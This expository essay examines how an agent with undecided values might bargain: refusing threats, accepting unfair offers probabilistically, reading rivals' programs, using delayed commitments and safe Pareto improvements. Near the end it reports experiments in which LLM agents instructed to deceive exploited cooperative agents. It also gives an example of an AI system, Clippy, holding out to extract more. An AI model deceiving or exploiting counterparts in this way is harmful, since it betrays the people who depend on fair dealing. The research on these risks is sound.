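A deliberator can also decide early on a bargaining policy, a rule for what to demand, accept and refuse, without promising anything about how it will use the units. If rivals know the policy before they commit, it may win the deliberator a good share while its values are still open. The simplest candidate is to refuse all threats.

### Refusing every threat

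In the earlier example, the rival that committed early could destroy something worth 30 units to the deliberator, losing 5 units itself. Suppose it threatens to do so unless the deliberator hands over 20 units. If the deliberator complies, the rival gains 20. If the deliberator refuses, the rival either loses 5 by carrying out the threat or backs down in public. A rival that cares only about units and knows that the deliberator always refuses will not make the threat.

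Refusing threats doesn't require refusing deals. As Baumann points out in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a successful bargain, unlike a payment to an extortionist, gives nobody a reason to harm you. But Baumann adds that the policy can fail if carrying out a threat earns the threatener respect or status, as it may for a member of the mafia or a school bully. If looking ruthless is worth more than 5 units to the early committer, it gains by destroying the target even when the deliberator refuses. Baumann expects carrying out threats to hurt the threatener's reputation in most cases, but considers this far from clear.

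### Telling a threat from a hard offer

Suppose the deliberator will end up with 10 units if it rejects a proposal and 25 if it accepts. This could be a trade, in which the deliberator has 10 units now and the rival offers to irrigate its land in return for part of the crop. It could also be extortion, in which the deliberator has 30 units now and the rival threatens to burn 20 of them unless the deliberator hands over 5. The payoffs are the same in both cases, but the deliberator's policy is to accept the trade and refuse the extortion.

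*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes blackmail from trade by comparing each with a default, which is roughly what happens if the other party does nothing. Blackmail leaves you only with options worse than the default, while trade offers you something better. But by the time you have to choose, the default can no longer happen, so you can't tell which case you are in from the outcomes still open to you. Without the concept of a default, a neighbour could count not blowing up your car as a charitable gift. The essay suggests that people may recognise blackmail by mental processes they don't understand, so following advice like "don't respond to blackmail" depends mostly on intuition.

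Doing nothing is not always the right default. In the discussion of the essay, one reader imagines a bystander who will save a drowning child only for $1,000. The child drowns if the bystander does nothing, but most people would still call the demand extortion because they think the bystander ought to help. When firefighters strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering the public, since they disagree about what each owes. A deliberator that has not settled its moral views can't always say what others owe it, so it can't rely on a default based on moral obligations.

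Another reader suggests asking what the rival would have done if it had thought you couldn't respond to incentives. By this test, the bystander is making a threat if they would have saved the child anyway, and selling a service if they would have walked past. The test concerns the rival's behaviour, so a deliberator can apply it before settling its own values. It also gives sensible answers in ordinary cases. Mikhail Samin, who argues that clever agents should not reward threats, accepts in the discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) that a bank is not making a threat when it says it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying, because repossession is in the bank's own interest.

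The test has a loophole. A rival that came to enjoy burning crops would burn them even if it expected no payment, so the test would count its demand as a trade. Rivals would therefore have a reason to make themselves cruel. The reader who noticed this also saw a possible answer, which is to ask why the rival changed. If it became cruel only because it expected its victims to pay, its demand is still a threat. But the deliberator would then need to know how the rival's motives developed, which the rival has a strong reason to hide.

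Law is a harder case, since governments enforce it partly by threatening punishment. Samin holds that threats made only to change people's behaviour would not work on smarter people. One reader objects that a state gains by punishing offenders anyway, because punishment deters others, so a smarter person should still take the threat seriously. A society that refused all threats would have to decide whether its neighbours' laws and trade sanctions count as threats.

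### Rivals who did not foresee the refusal

The early committer may have bound itself to its threat before it learned of the deliberator's policy, or after wrongly guessing that the deliberator would give in. It then destroys the target, and the deliberator loses 30 units instead of 20.

Suppose a deliberator loses 20 units when it gives in to a threat and 30 when it refuses. If it always gives in, every rival threatens it. If it always refuses, a rival threatens it only if the rival committed without foreseeing the refusal, which happens with probability *p*. The deliberator's average loss is then 30*p*, so refusing is better if *p* is less than two-thirds. But once a threat arrives, giving in would save 10 units. If rivals expect the deliberator to do that, its policy no longer deters them, so it has to bind itself to refuse.

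A reader of Samin's essay points out that the rival faces the same choice. Each side wants to ignore the other's commitments so that the other has to adapt, the deliberator through its policy and the rival through its threat. The reader notes that the targets of threats could cooperate with each other, which might favour the refusers, but thinks other asymmetries might favour the threateners.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

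When the early committer demands 80 of the 100 units and does no harm if the deliberator refuses, it is making a hard offer, not a threat. If the deliberator refuses every share below 50 and the early committer can no longer lower its demand, both get nothing.

Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) proposes a strategy between surrender and flat refusal, which is to accept a bargain you consider unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under a fair one. Suppose the deliberator thinks 50 units each is fair. It should refuse 40 if the rival would keep 60, because accepting would reward the rival for claiming that more than half is fair. It can accept 40 if the rival gets only 48 and the remaining 12 go to waste. Each side can prepare a series of such steps down from its own ideal, and the two series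 should meet unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) later formalized the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited.

In a later version, from the online novel *planecrash*, Yudkowsky uses chance instead of deliberate waste. Children dividing 12 sweets learn to accept an offer of five slightly less than six times in seven. More generally, if the rival's fair share is *F* and it proposes to keep *x*, the deliberator accepts with a probability slightly below *F/x*. If the rival's fair share is 50 of the 100 units and it proposes to keep 80, the deliberator accepts with a probability slightly under 62.5 per cent. The rival can then expect slightly less than 50, so it would have done better to propose an even split.

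| Units the rival keeps | Deliberator accepts just under | Deliberator's average |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 33 |
| 70 | 71% | 21 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 90 | 56% | 5.6 |

Yudkowsky makes the shortfall slightly bigger for bigger demands, so a rival always loses by asking for more. The deliberator still accepts more than half the time in each of these cases, and it does better against a stubborn rival than if it refused every unfair offer.

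Samin extends the rule to other games, including a version of Chicken. If one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 100. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves is worth 2 on average to each. If the rival instead commits to going straight, the deliberator swerves 97 per cent of the time, so the rival gains 1.85 on average, less than from the coin toss. The deliberator loses about 4 on average, compared with 100 if it never swerved.

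The rule lets the deliberator give in much less often when the rival loses little by carrying out its threat. In the example of the threatened target, the rival gains 20 if the deliberator pays, loses 5 if it doesn't, and gets nothing if it leaves the deliberator alone. The deliberator can therefore pay slightly less than a fifth of the time, which reduces its average loss only from 30 to 28. If the rival lost 95 by destroying the target, the deliberator could pay up to 82 per cent of the time.

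To use the rule, the deliberator needs to know the rival's payoffs. If it thought the rival would lose 95 units by destroying the target, when the true loss was 5, it would give in so often that each threat would earn the rival about 15 units. Samin advises a party that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse threats outright. Yudkowsky adds that the rival's other opportunities matter, because a rival that can make the same offer to someone else loses little when the deliberator refuses.

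A refusal must also be final. Suppose the deliberator accepts an offer of 10 units 55 per cent of the time, and is willing to take 50 if the rival comes back with a better offer. A rival can then open with 10, offer 50 after a refusal, and keep an average of 72 units (0.55 × 90 + 0.45 × 50). Samin suggests rejecting the opening offers of anyone who might improve them, explaining the policy, and randomizing only on the final offer. One reader replied that rivals sometimes have honest reasons to come back, such as discovering that their alternatives are worse than they thought. A deliberator that never reopened talks would lose those deals, but if it did reopen them, it would find it hard to tell new information from a bargaining tactic.

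### Whether rivals will adapt to the policy

Samin's defence of the rule rests on logical decision theory, a family of views on which an agent should choose as if its choice also settled what anyone predicting its reasoning would conclude. Such an agent responds the same way to an offer of 20 units whether or not the rival committed to it beforehand. Others can see that extreme demands don't work, so they seldom make them. Samin concludes that smart agents probably won't get into commitment races.

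A reader points out that you would swerve if a boulder rolled towards your car, even though the boulder can't respond to your policy, so rivals would gain by making themselves resemble boulders. Samin answers that an agent swerves for a natural boulder, but not for one that somebody set rolling because they expected people to swerve. A deliberator facing a machine that can only demand 80 units would therefore have to find out why somebody built it that way. Another reader notes that companies already use a similar tactic when they send customer service staff who have no authority to discuss terms.

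Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, had already disputed this kind of argument in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). DiGiovanni argues that demanding a fair share and rejecting unfair offers in proportion to their unfairness solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt that policy, or if rivals choose their own policies in response to it.

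DiGiovanni doubts that nearly everyone would adopt it. Agents may have to bargain before they become very capable. Two agents that accept the same decision theory may still model the situation differently or notice different evidence. It is also unclear which way of bargaining capable agents would converge on, because the best way depends on whom an agent expects to meet.

The deliberator refuses to let a rival's policy influence its own, so that the rival can't exploit it. But the rival can reason the same way, and may not respond as hoped. In 2026, Samin proposed the acceptance rule in response to DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, as a solution that smart agents would reach without special research. DiGiovanni replied that it isn't sensible to threaten someone you know has this policy, but that the rival may have committed while expecting a different one.

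The two positions differ over how many rivals will have made that mistake. Suppose that a deliberator that always accepts gets 20 units, because every rival demands 80. If it adopts the acceptance rule, rivals that foresee this offer 50, while the others demand 80 and leave it with an average of 12.5. The rule is better than always accepting if fewer than 80 per cent of rivals fail to foresee it. Refusing every share below 50 would be better than always accepting only if fewer than 60 per cent of rivals failed to foresee the refusal. DiGiovanni's objection therefore shows that the rule can leave the deliberator worse off, but not that always accepting is better.

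*Taboo “equilibrium”* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives a reason why rivals might commit without first looking at the policy. Suppose Alice has registered her bargaining instructions on a trusted server, and Bob can read them before choosing his own. If Alice learns that Bob has looked, she may infer that he intends to adapt to her demands, so she gains by instructing her software to demand more from people who look. Bob expects this, and may prefer to commit without looking and accept some risk of conflict. A deliberator can reduce this fear by proving that it makes the same demands whether or not its rival has looked.

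Bob could instead try to predict Alice's policy from her past behaviour. DiGiovanni thinks this would often fail, because the stakes in her earlier dealings may have been much lower, or an authority may have enforced the rules. Bob also can't safely assume that Alice thinks as he does, since rational agents may fall into several groups that reason differently.

The rule also gives some rivals a reason not to join. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, an AI system called Clippy has goals that conflict with those of a system called Friendly. Clippy considers Yudkowsky's 2013 procedure of stepping down from each side's ideal. It is confident that Friendly would back down without a fight if they didn't use the procedure. It also expects Friendly would demand more if Friendly knew the procedure would prevent the worst outcomes, so Clippy refuses to take part. Friendly could promise not to demand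 more if Clippy joins, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure.

DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. Aggressive demands are riskier than fair ones because fewer kinds of agent will accept them. DiGiovanni and Samin disagree about whether anyone can count on this without further work.

### Fairness depends on values

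The acceptance rule needs a figure for the rival's fair share. Yudkowsky's 2013 post assumes a "magical" solution that supplies it, because there is no standard way to split value evenly between two parties. If the deliberator multiplied all its values by ten, it would want the same things, but giving each side an equal amount of value would mean dividing the units differently.

Two well-known solutions avoid this difficulty, because changing the scale of one side's values doesn't affect them. The Nash bargaining solution picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. If each side values all units equally, both solutions give each side 50 units.

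Now suppose the deliberator can use only 50 units, and any more are worthless to it.

- The Nash solution is still 50 each. The product of the gains is 50 × 50 = 2,500, and giving either side more would reduce it.
- The most the deliberator could gain is 50, and the most the rival could gain is 100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, which is about 33 units for the deliberator and 67 for the rival.

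A deliberator that wants land for forests may be able to use all 100 units, while one that wants it for hospitals may need only 50. Until it knows which it wants, its Kalai–Smorodinsky share could be 50 or 33. Even if it averages the two plans, it has to compare the two sets of values before it can say what share is fair. With equal credence in each plan, its share is 40 if it treats complete success as equally valuable under both, and about 43 if it treats each usable unit as equally valuable under both.

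The deliberator can't tell which solution it would prefer, either. If it can use only 50 units, it does better under the Nash solution than under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If its value for units instead grows with their square root, so that four times as many units are worth twice as much to it, it does better under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Against a rival that values every unit equally, it then gets about 38 units, compared with about 33 under Nash.

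Two parties with honest but different ideas of fairness can therefore clash. If the deliberator can use only 50 units and follows the Nash solution, it demands 50. If its rival follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, it demands 67, for a total of 117. DiGiovanni stresses that solutions of this kind work only if the parties agree on what counts as fair, which even advanced AI systems may fail to do. Under the acceptance rule, the deliberator would accept the rival's proposal slightly less than 75 per cent of the time, so both would get nothing about one time in four.

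A reader of Yudkowsky's 2013 post proposed giving each side what the other side considers its fair share. The rival would then get 50 units and the deliberator 33, and 17 would go to waste, but they would never end up with nothing. Neither side could gain by exaggerating its own fair share, because its opinion affects only what the other side receives. Other readers objected that a side would therefore also lose nothing by cutting the other's share out of spite, or by threatening to.

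Solutions based on the parties' values also reward lying about those values. Shlomi, a commenter on Yudkowsky's rule, makes this point about any bargaining method that leaves no gains unused. In the last example, a deliberator that can use only 50 units would raise its Kalai–Smorodinsky share from 33 to 50 by pretending that it could use all 100. A deliberator that is truly undecided can't report its values accurately, and if it says "we might need all of it", its rival may think it is bluffing.

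### Dividing resources by a formula

The parties could instead divide the resources by a fixed formula, such as equal numbers of units for each party or for each member. Neither then has to reveal or even know what the units are worth to it. Suppose there are 50 units of ore and 50 of forest. An even split gives each party 25 of each. If the rival cares only about ore, this leaves it with forest it doesn't value, but the deliberator can trade its ore for that forest later, once it knows what it wants.

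A formula still needs an agreed list of parties. If each party gets an equal share, a rival that splits into three gets 75 of the 100 units. If each member does, an AI system that can copy itself gains by doing so. The deliberator may have to decide whether copies count, a moral question it might have wanted to leave open.

DiGiovanni discusses a formula based on strength, a "mock fight" in which each side receives a share equal to its chance of winning a real one. The formula needs no information about values, but each side has a reason to exaggerate its chances, and the other may have no way to check. It also favours whoever is stronger at the time, so a deliberator that expects to fall behind should agree to it early or not at all. If a real fight would be destructive enough, a rival can point out that both sides would be better off avoiding it even if the rival took everything. The parties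 could therefore still bind themselves to different formulas.

An even split is probably the easiest formula to defend, because it treats the parties alike and needs few facts. A deliberator that committed to it would sometimes get less than under a more careful rule. It would still have to decide, as in the case of the fish farms, whether to accept fewer units in return for limits on what its rival does with the rest.

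### Promising too much too soon

Committing to a policy in haste can be worse than having no policy. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice worries about a damaging conflict with Bob, so she commits to accepting any offer above 20 of the 100 units they are dividing. She hasn't yet thought of Yudkowsky's acceptance rule, which she would have preferred. If Bob knows about her commitment, he can offer 21 units and be sure she will accept. If she had adopted the acceptance rule and Bob had known this, he would have done best to offer 50.

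Alice could have made this mistake even if she had known exactly what she wanted the units for, because she had not considered enough ways of bargaining. A deliberator that fixes its policy early needs to have thought hard about bargaining, even if it has barely started to think about its goals.

An agent may also be able to fix only part of its policy. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) lets agents make some commitments early and choose their full bargaining procedure after learning more. For example, an AI system might follow a published specification that requires it to bargain impartially. Alice could have committed to refusing anything below 20 units and left open how she would respond to larger offers. She could then still have adopted the acceptance rule when she heard of it.

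Partial commitments are also risky. If Alice announces only that she will refuse less than 20, Bob may assume she would settle for about 20 and commit to offering 21 before she has decided anything else. If she sets the minimum at 50 to prevent this, he may already have committed to demanding 70. She could also reserve the right to replace her policy if she discovers a better one, but Bob would then have a reason to persuade her that a policy that gives him more is better.

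## Commitments that depend on what others commit to

When the early committer binds itself to demanding 80 units, it will hold out for 80 whatever the deliberator does. It could instead bind itself to an even split with anyone who makes the same commitment, and to a tougher demand against everyone else. Conditional commitments like this can secure deals that unconditional ones can't, and some of them limit the losses when demands are incompatible.

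### Where a plain commitment is useless

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, so both defect, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

A player can get the other to cooperate by committing to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. The other player then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. An unconditional commitment doesn't achieve this. If one player commits to cooperating, the other gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating, so it defects. If one player commits to defecting, the other defects too.

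A conditional commitment works when one player can respond to the other's move. But if two players commit to matching each other, they can fulfil their commitments either by cooperating together or by defecting together. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome fulfils both commitments. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that both advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both adverts.

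One solution is to make each commitment respond to the other party's commitment rather than to the resulting action. For example, if two shops each advertised a price of $500 and promised to charge $50 less than the other's advertised price, both would charge $450.

They also describe a divorcing couple who face the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma and can hire lawyers. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else, including people without a lawyer. Whatever one spouse does, the other can do no better than hire a flexible lawyer. If both hire flexible lawyers, each gets a payoff of 3.

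### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can make this kind of commitment precise, because a program is both a set of instructions and a text that another program can read. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines two players who each submit a program to a computer, which runs both. Each program can read the other before it chooses an action. Suppose both players submit this one:

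```
if the other player's program is identical to mine:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by changing programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

When programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, two players with the same intentions will defect against each other if one of them has named a variable differently. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposes programs that look for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with them, and cooperate if they find one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs find these proofs even if their texts differ. Such a program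 never cooperates with a defector, since there is no proof that a defector will cooperate. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) suggests a simpler program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it.

The programs could also be company bylaws or national constitutions, if outsiders can read them and know that they will be followed. Real parties rarely know this much about each other. In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) found in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that the less programs can learn about each other, the less cooperation they can sustain.

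### Too many stable outcomes

Tennenholtz's method can stabilize not only mutual cooperation but any outcome the players' strategies can produce, provided each player gets at least its threat point, which is the most it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the division of 100 units, each party's threat point is zero, because its rival can always demand everything. So both parties could submit a program that demands 50 if the other program is identical and 100 if it isn't. They could also both submit a program that gives 80 to the early committer and 20 to the deliberator if the programs are identical, and demands 100 if they differ. In either case, neither party would gain by switching to a different program on its own.

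Kalai and colleagues prove a similar result for two parties who may also decline to commit. They call it a folk theorem because it covers the same range of outcomes as the folk theorem for parties who meet repeatedly, but it requires only one meeting. To reach the whole range, the parties sometimes have to draw lots together. In one example, each of two players can fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything.

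If both players fight with the same probability and don't coordinate, they can expect at most about 3.1 each. If they toss a fair coin to decide who gives way, they can expect 5 each. To stop either from rigging the toss, each can secretly choose heads or tails and let the outcome depend on whether the choices match. If one player chooses at random, the other can't change the odds. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs that simulate each other also can't reach the full range of payoffs unless they share a source of randomness.

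These theorems don't determine which stable outcome the parties will choose, so the parties can still disagree over which program to submit. If the deliberator submits the program for an even split and the early committer submits the one for an 80–20 split, the texts differ, so each program demands 100 and both parties get nothing.

The programs also do not remove the advantage of moving first. Both theorems assume that the parties submit their commitments at the same time. If the early committer publishes a program that always asks for 80 before the deliberator has written its own, the deliberator's best reply is still to ask for 20. A rival might offer to drop its demand if it conflicts with another. Such an offer would have helped the two AI systems that each locked in a demand for 60 per cent, but anyone who knew about it could make a high demand and wait for the rival to withdraw.

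### Commitments with a delay

A protocol called Boomerang is meant to prevent such clashes by making every commitment provisional for a fixed time. It needs a system that records when each party published its commitment, such as a public blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls) or a powerful international body.

Suppose each demand becomes binding a week after it is published. The early committer publishes a demand for 80 on Monday, and the deliberator, which hasn't seen it, publishes a demand for 50 on Tuesday. Before its demand becomes binding, each party files a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it, and opens that decision after the deadline. A party may make its decision depend on another's only if its own deadline comes later, so the deliberator can file "withdraw if the early committer keeps its demand", but the early committer can't do the same. The early committer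 keeps its 80, and the deliberator withdraws and takes 20. Otherwise, both would have got nothing.

The delay has to be compulsory, since otherwise parties would race to end it. The protocol also lets anyone who learns a sealed decision before the deadline cancel the commitment, which stops parties from proving early that they will keep their demands. Parties could still hurry to file their decisions as a signal, because a party that files within minutes probably doesn't mean to withdraw; otherwise it would have waited to study its rivals. The protocol therefore accepts no decisions until part of the delay has passed. The only race left is to publish first at the start.

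A hasty first commitment may still produce a poor outcome, so the protocol has a rule that allows bargaining. In its version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 10, and the one who swerves hits a shrubbery and loses 20. Alice has committed first to going straight. Bob offers to stop if she stops, to declare publicly that she is the braver driver, and to pay her 1. Both would do better under this offer, with Alice gaining 11 instead of 10 and Bob losing 1 instead of 20. Alice would have to withdraw her commitment before Bob's offer became binding, so the rule lets Bob allow her decision to depend on his. Alice can turn the offer down and hope for a better one, so the protocol needs a deadline for offers.

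When the parties are simply dividing 100 units, this rule gains the deliberator nothing, because no other split is better for both parties than 80 and 20. Boomerang protects the deliberator from a clash and gives it time to study its rival's demand, but it still rewards whoever published first.

The protocol also has gaps. The deliberator could keep its demand for 50 to try to frighten the early committer into withdrawing, or to build a reputation for ruthlessness. A party could announce its decision and pay a reliable agent to file it under seal. Others couldn't cancel the commitment because they wouldn't know its contents for certain, but the announcement would be nearly as convincing as proof. Parties could also bind themselves outside the system, unless enough others agreed to penalise them for it. Such an agreement is easier to reach while nobody knows who will be fastest to commit.

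### Making a clash less costly

Boomerang is meant to avoid clashes. Another approach is to use safe Pareto improvements to make the clashes that still happen less destructive. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

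Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements in 2022 for people who send delegates to bargain for them and have no idea how likely the delegates are to agree. For example, two parties might expect their delegates to start a war over some territory. The parties can instruct the delegates to hold a lottery instead, with the same odds as the war. Each side keeps its chance of winning the territory, and both avoid the damage of fighting. Surrogate goals, which are harmless extra concerns that an agent adopts to draw threats away from what it cares about, can also work as safe Pareto improvements.

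DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, apply the idea to programs that read each other, when each party has its own estimate of what the other will submit. They add a second stage to whatever program a party would have used anyway, which they call its default:

```
read the other party's program
if it can also renegotiate:
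    work out what the two defaults would do against each other
    if both programs propose the same improvement on that result:
        do my part of the improvement
    else:
        do my part of the default result
else:
    run my default against the other program
```

In their example, two people have AI assistants that must agree on a time for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both people get nothing. Each person thinks the other will probably submit a program that gives way to anyone who always insists on their favourite slot. So each submits a program that always insists, and both get nothing. If both programs could also renegotiate, and both proposed slot 3 whenever their initial choices clashed, each person would get 1.

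A party loses nothing by adding this stage if the other program doesn't treat the party differently because of it. If the two programs propose the same improvement, both parties are at least as well off. Otherwise, both programs do what they would have done anyway. But proposing the same improvement could be as hard as agreeing on a time for the meeting.

DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program list several outcomes it would accept. If the lists overlap, the programs choose a shared outcome where neither party can do better without the other doing worse. Each list can depend on the other party's program, so a party can accept a modest outcome to reach agreement with a stubborn rival without giving up a better one with an accommodating rival.

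Suppose that when the deliberator demands 50 units and the early committer demands 80, they fight and each ends up with −40. The deliberator might list every outcome that gives neither party more than 50, and the early committer might list every outcome that gives the deliberator at most 20 and itself at most 80. The best outcome on both lists gives the deliberator 20 and the early committer 50, leaving 30 units unused.

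The early committer has a reason not to offer this, because the deliberator would get 20 whether it conceded or clashed, and so would have no reason to concede. The early committer can avoid the problem by adding only outcomes that give the deliberator no more than the 0 it would get by giving up all 100 units. The deliberator can do the same. The only outcome both parties add is to call off the fight and leave the units unclaimed, which gives each of them 0 instead of −40.

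DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a general bound. Under their assumptions, each party prefers a program that leaves it no worse off than in the efficient outcome it likes least, meaning the worst outcome for it that can't be improved without hurting someone. So nobody ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded. The bound helps a lot when conflict destroys things the parties already own, but it doesn't help when a failed negotiation only leaves them with nothing, as in the original 100-unit case, where a clash gives each party 0.

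### What renegotiation takes for granted

The proof assumes that the programs can read each other exactly and recognise which ones renegotiate, that the parties submit them at the same time, and that both parties know what each outcome is worth to the other. A government could publish a law that has the same effect, but its rivals would have to trust courts to apply it as written.

It also assumes that nobody punishes a party for being willing to renegotiate. In the original 100-unit case, the deliberator should hold out for 50 instead of taking 20 if the probability *p* that the early committer gives way is above 0.4. If the deliberator loses 40 in a clash, holding out is better only when 50*p* − 40(1 − *p*) > 20, so *p* must exceed two-thirds. Renegotiation lowers the threshold back to 0.4. The deliberator will therefore hold out more often, and the early committer can use the same reasoning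 to demand more.

A rival that expects this may refuse to renegotiate, as DiGiovanni's Clippy did in the previous section. It would want evidence that the deliberator demands the same amount whether or not the rival takes part. The rival can check this by reading the program. It might also want to know that the deliberator would have demanded only 50 if the deliberator had never expected to renegotiate. The program can't show this, because the deliberator chose its demand before writing the program. Researchers haven't settled which assurance a rival would need.

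Finally, the option works only if no one has already ruled it out. If the early committer has signed an unconditional contract to fight anyone who refuses its demand, it can't call off the fight, even if both sides would prefer that. DiGiovanni warns that AI systems, or the people supervising them, may make such commitments before considering safe Pareto improvements. A party can easily avoid this mistake by adding an exception to its commitment for outcomes that both sides prefer to a fight.

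### Tests with learning agents and language models

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained AI agents to make conditional commitments without reading each other's programs. Each agent proposes an action, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit. The proposals become binding only if everyone commits. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, while agents that learned independently ended up defecting. Against a player that always proposed defection, the trained agents' rule was to decline to commit and to defect.

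Zhu and colleagues also tried a game in which one player could gain 2 only if the other lost 1. When agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, so both gained overall. Mutual defection is still stable in their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the researchers added a training penalty for proposals that would leave anyone worse off than with no agreement. The games are also nearly symmetrical and have an obvious fair arrangement, so they provide little evidence about a rival that wants 80 of the 100 units.

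Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read and write programs of the kind Tennenholtz imagined. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, they gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84 per cent when every name in the code was scrambled. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but a party that staked 100 units on its reading of a rival's program would need an error rate much lower than one in eight.

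In a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, and could see each other's previous program before writing the next. Some were instructed to cooperate, some to deceive, and some only to maximise their own payoff. The deceptive and self-interested agents moderately exploited the cooperative ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the more successful types of agent became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either a population of cooperators or one of deceivers could last. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the self-interested agents took over.

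After the first round, the agents' programs relied much less on reading the opponent's code and more on its past moves. The cooperation may therefore result as much from repeated play as from transparency. A deliberator that faces a single decisive negotiation would have only transparency to support cooperation.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), o4-mini rewrote one player's program in response to the other's code. The programs quickly found the best outcome in three simple games, but their results were unstable in a task where two agents gather food together. The players had the same goals in every task, so the experiment tested coordination, not bargaining. Nobody has published comparable results for renegotiation. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, plans to test whether models make or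 endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements.

### What a deliberator can submit

A deliberator can't submit a program that leaves its response undecided, because Kalai and colleagues require every commitment to give a definite response to every commitment the other party might make. Submitting nothing is also a disadvantage, since the flexible lawyer in their example is aggressive towards anyone who hasn't hired one. So the program must give definite responses while the deliberator's values remain undecided.

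An agent with undecided values can write a conditional commitment as a program defined in terms of units. The program could ask for 50 units and agree to an even split with any program that does the same, even if the text of the two programs differs. Against a program that always demands 80, it could use the acceptance rule from the previous section, which accepts just often enough that the rival can expect slightly less than 50 units.

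Adding a renegotiation stage changes how often the deliberator can accept a high demand. If a clash without renegotiation leaves each party with −40, the deliberator can accept a demand for 80 just under 75 per cent of the time, and it can expect about 5 units. If renegotiation raises each party's payoff from a clash to 0, the deliberator has to accept less often, just under 62.5 per cent of the time, but it can expect about 12.5 units. The rival can expect slightly less than 50 either way, so renegotiation helps the deliberator without hurting the rival.

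But the deliberator may not know which outcomes are improvements. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the rival will cover its share of the land with fish farms, and that each farmed unit is as bad for the deliberator as losing 3 units if fish matter. The outcome that gives the deliberator 20 units and the rival 50 is worth 20 if fish don't matter, but 20 − 150 = −130 if they do, which is much worse than the −40 the deliberator gets from a fight. A deliberator that weights the two views by its credences should accept this outcome only if its credence that fish matter is below 0.4.

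Leaving all the land unclaimed is worth 0 on both views, so the deliberator can agree to it without deciding about the fish. Before its values are settled, it can safely list outcomes that are better than a clash on every view it takes seriously. It can add more outcomes later, if its commitment allows that and its rival hasn't already fixed a list.

Writing the program in units also helps keep the deliberator's credences private, even from a rival that reads the program. But the proof about renegotiation assumes each party knows what outcomes are worth to the other, and a deliberator may have to reveal something to reach a good deal. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* studies commitments that disclose private information only if the other party's commitment meets certain conditions. It gives examples where such commitments make an efficient deal possible and the ability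 to disclose information unconditionally does not. The deliberator could write its program to reveal that it cares more about forest than ore only if the other party's program can't use that information to make a threat.

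## Updateless policies that leave room to learn

A deliberator that fixes its bargaining policy early will later learn things that make the policy look wrong. If it changes course every time, rivals will learn that its policy gives way under pressure, but if it never does, it may follow a foolish plan forever. Several researchers have looked for something in between, starting from updateless policies. An agent chooses an updateless policy as the best plan from an earlier standpoint and keeps it even after new information favours departing from it.

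### Threats that never arrive

In an earlier example, a rival threatened to destroy something worth 30 units to the deliberator unless it handed over 20. A policy of refusing deters such threats, but the deliberator has to bind itself to the policy, because handing over the 20 units looks better once a threat has arrived.

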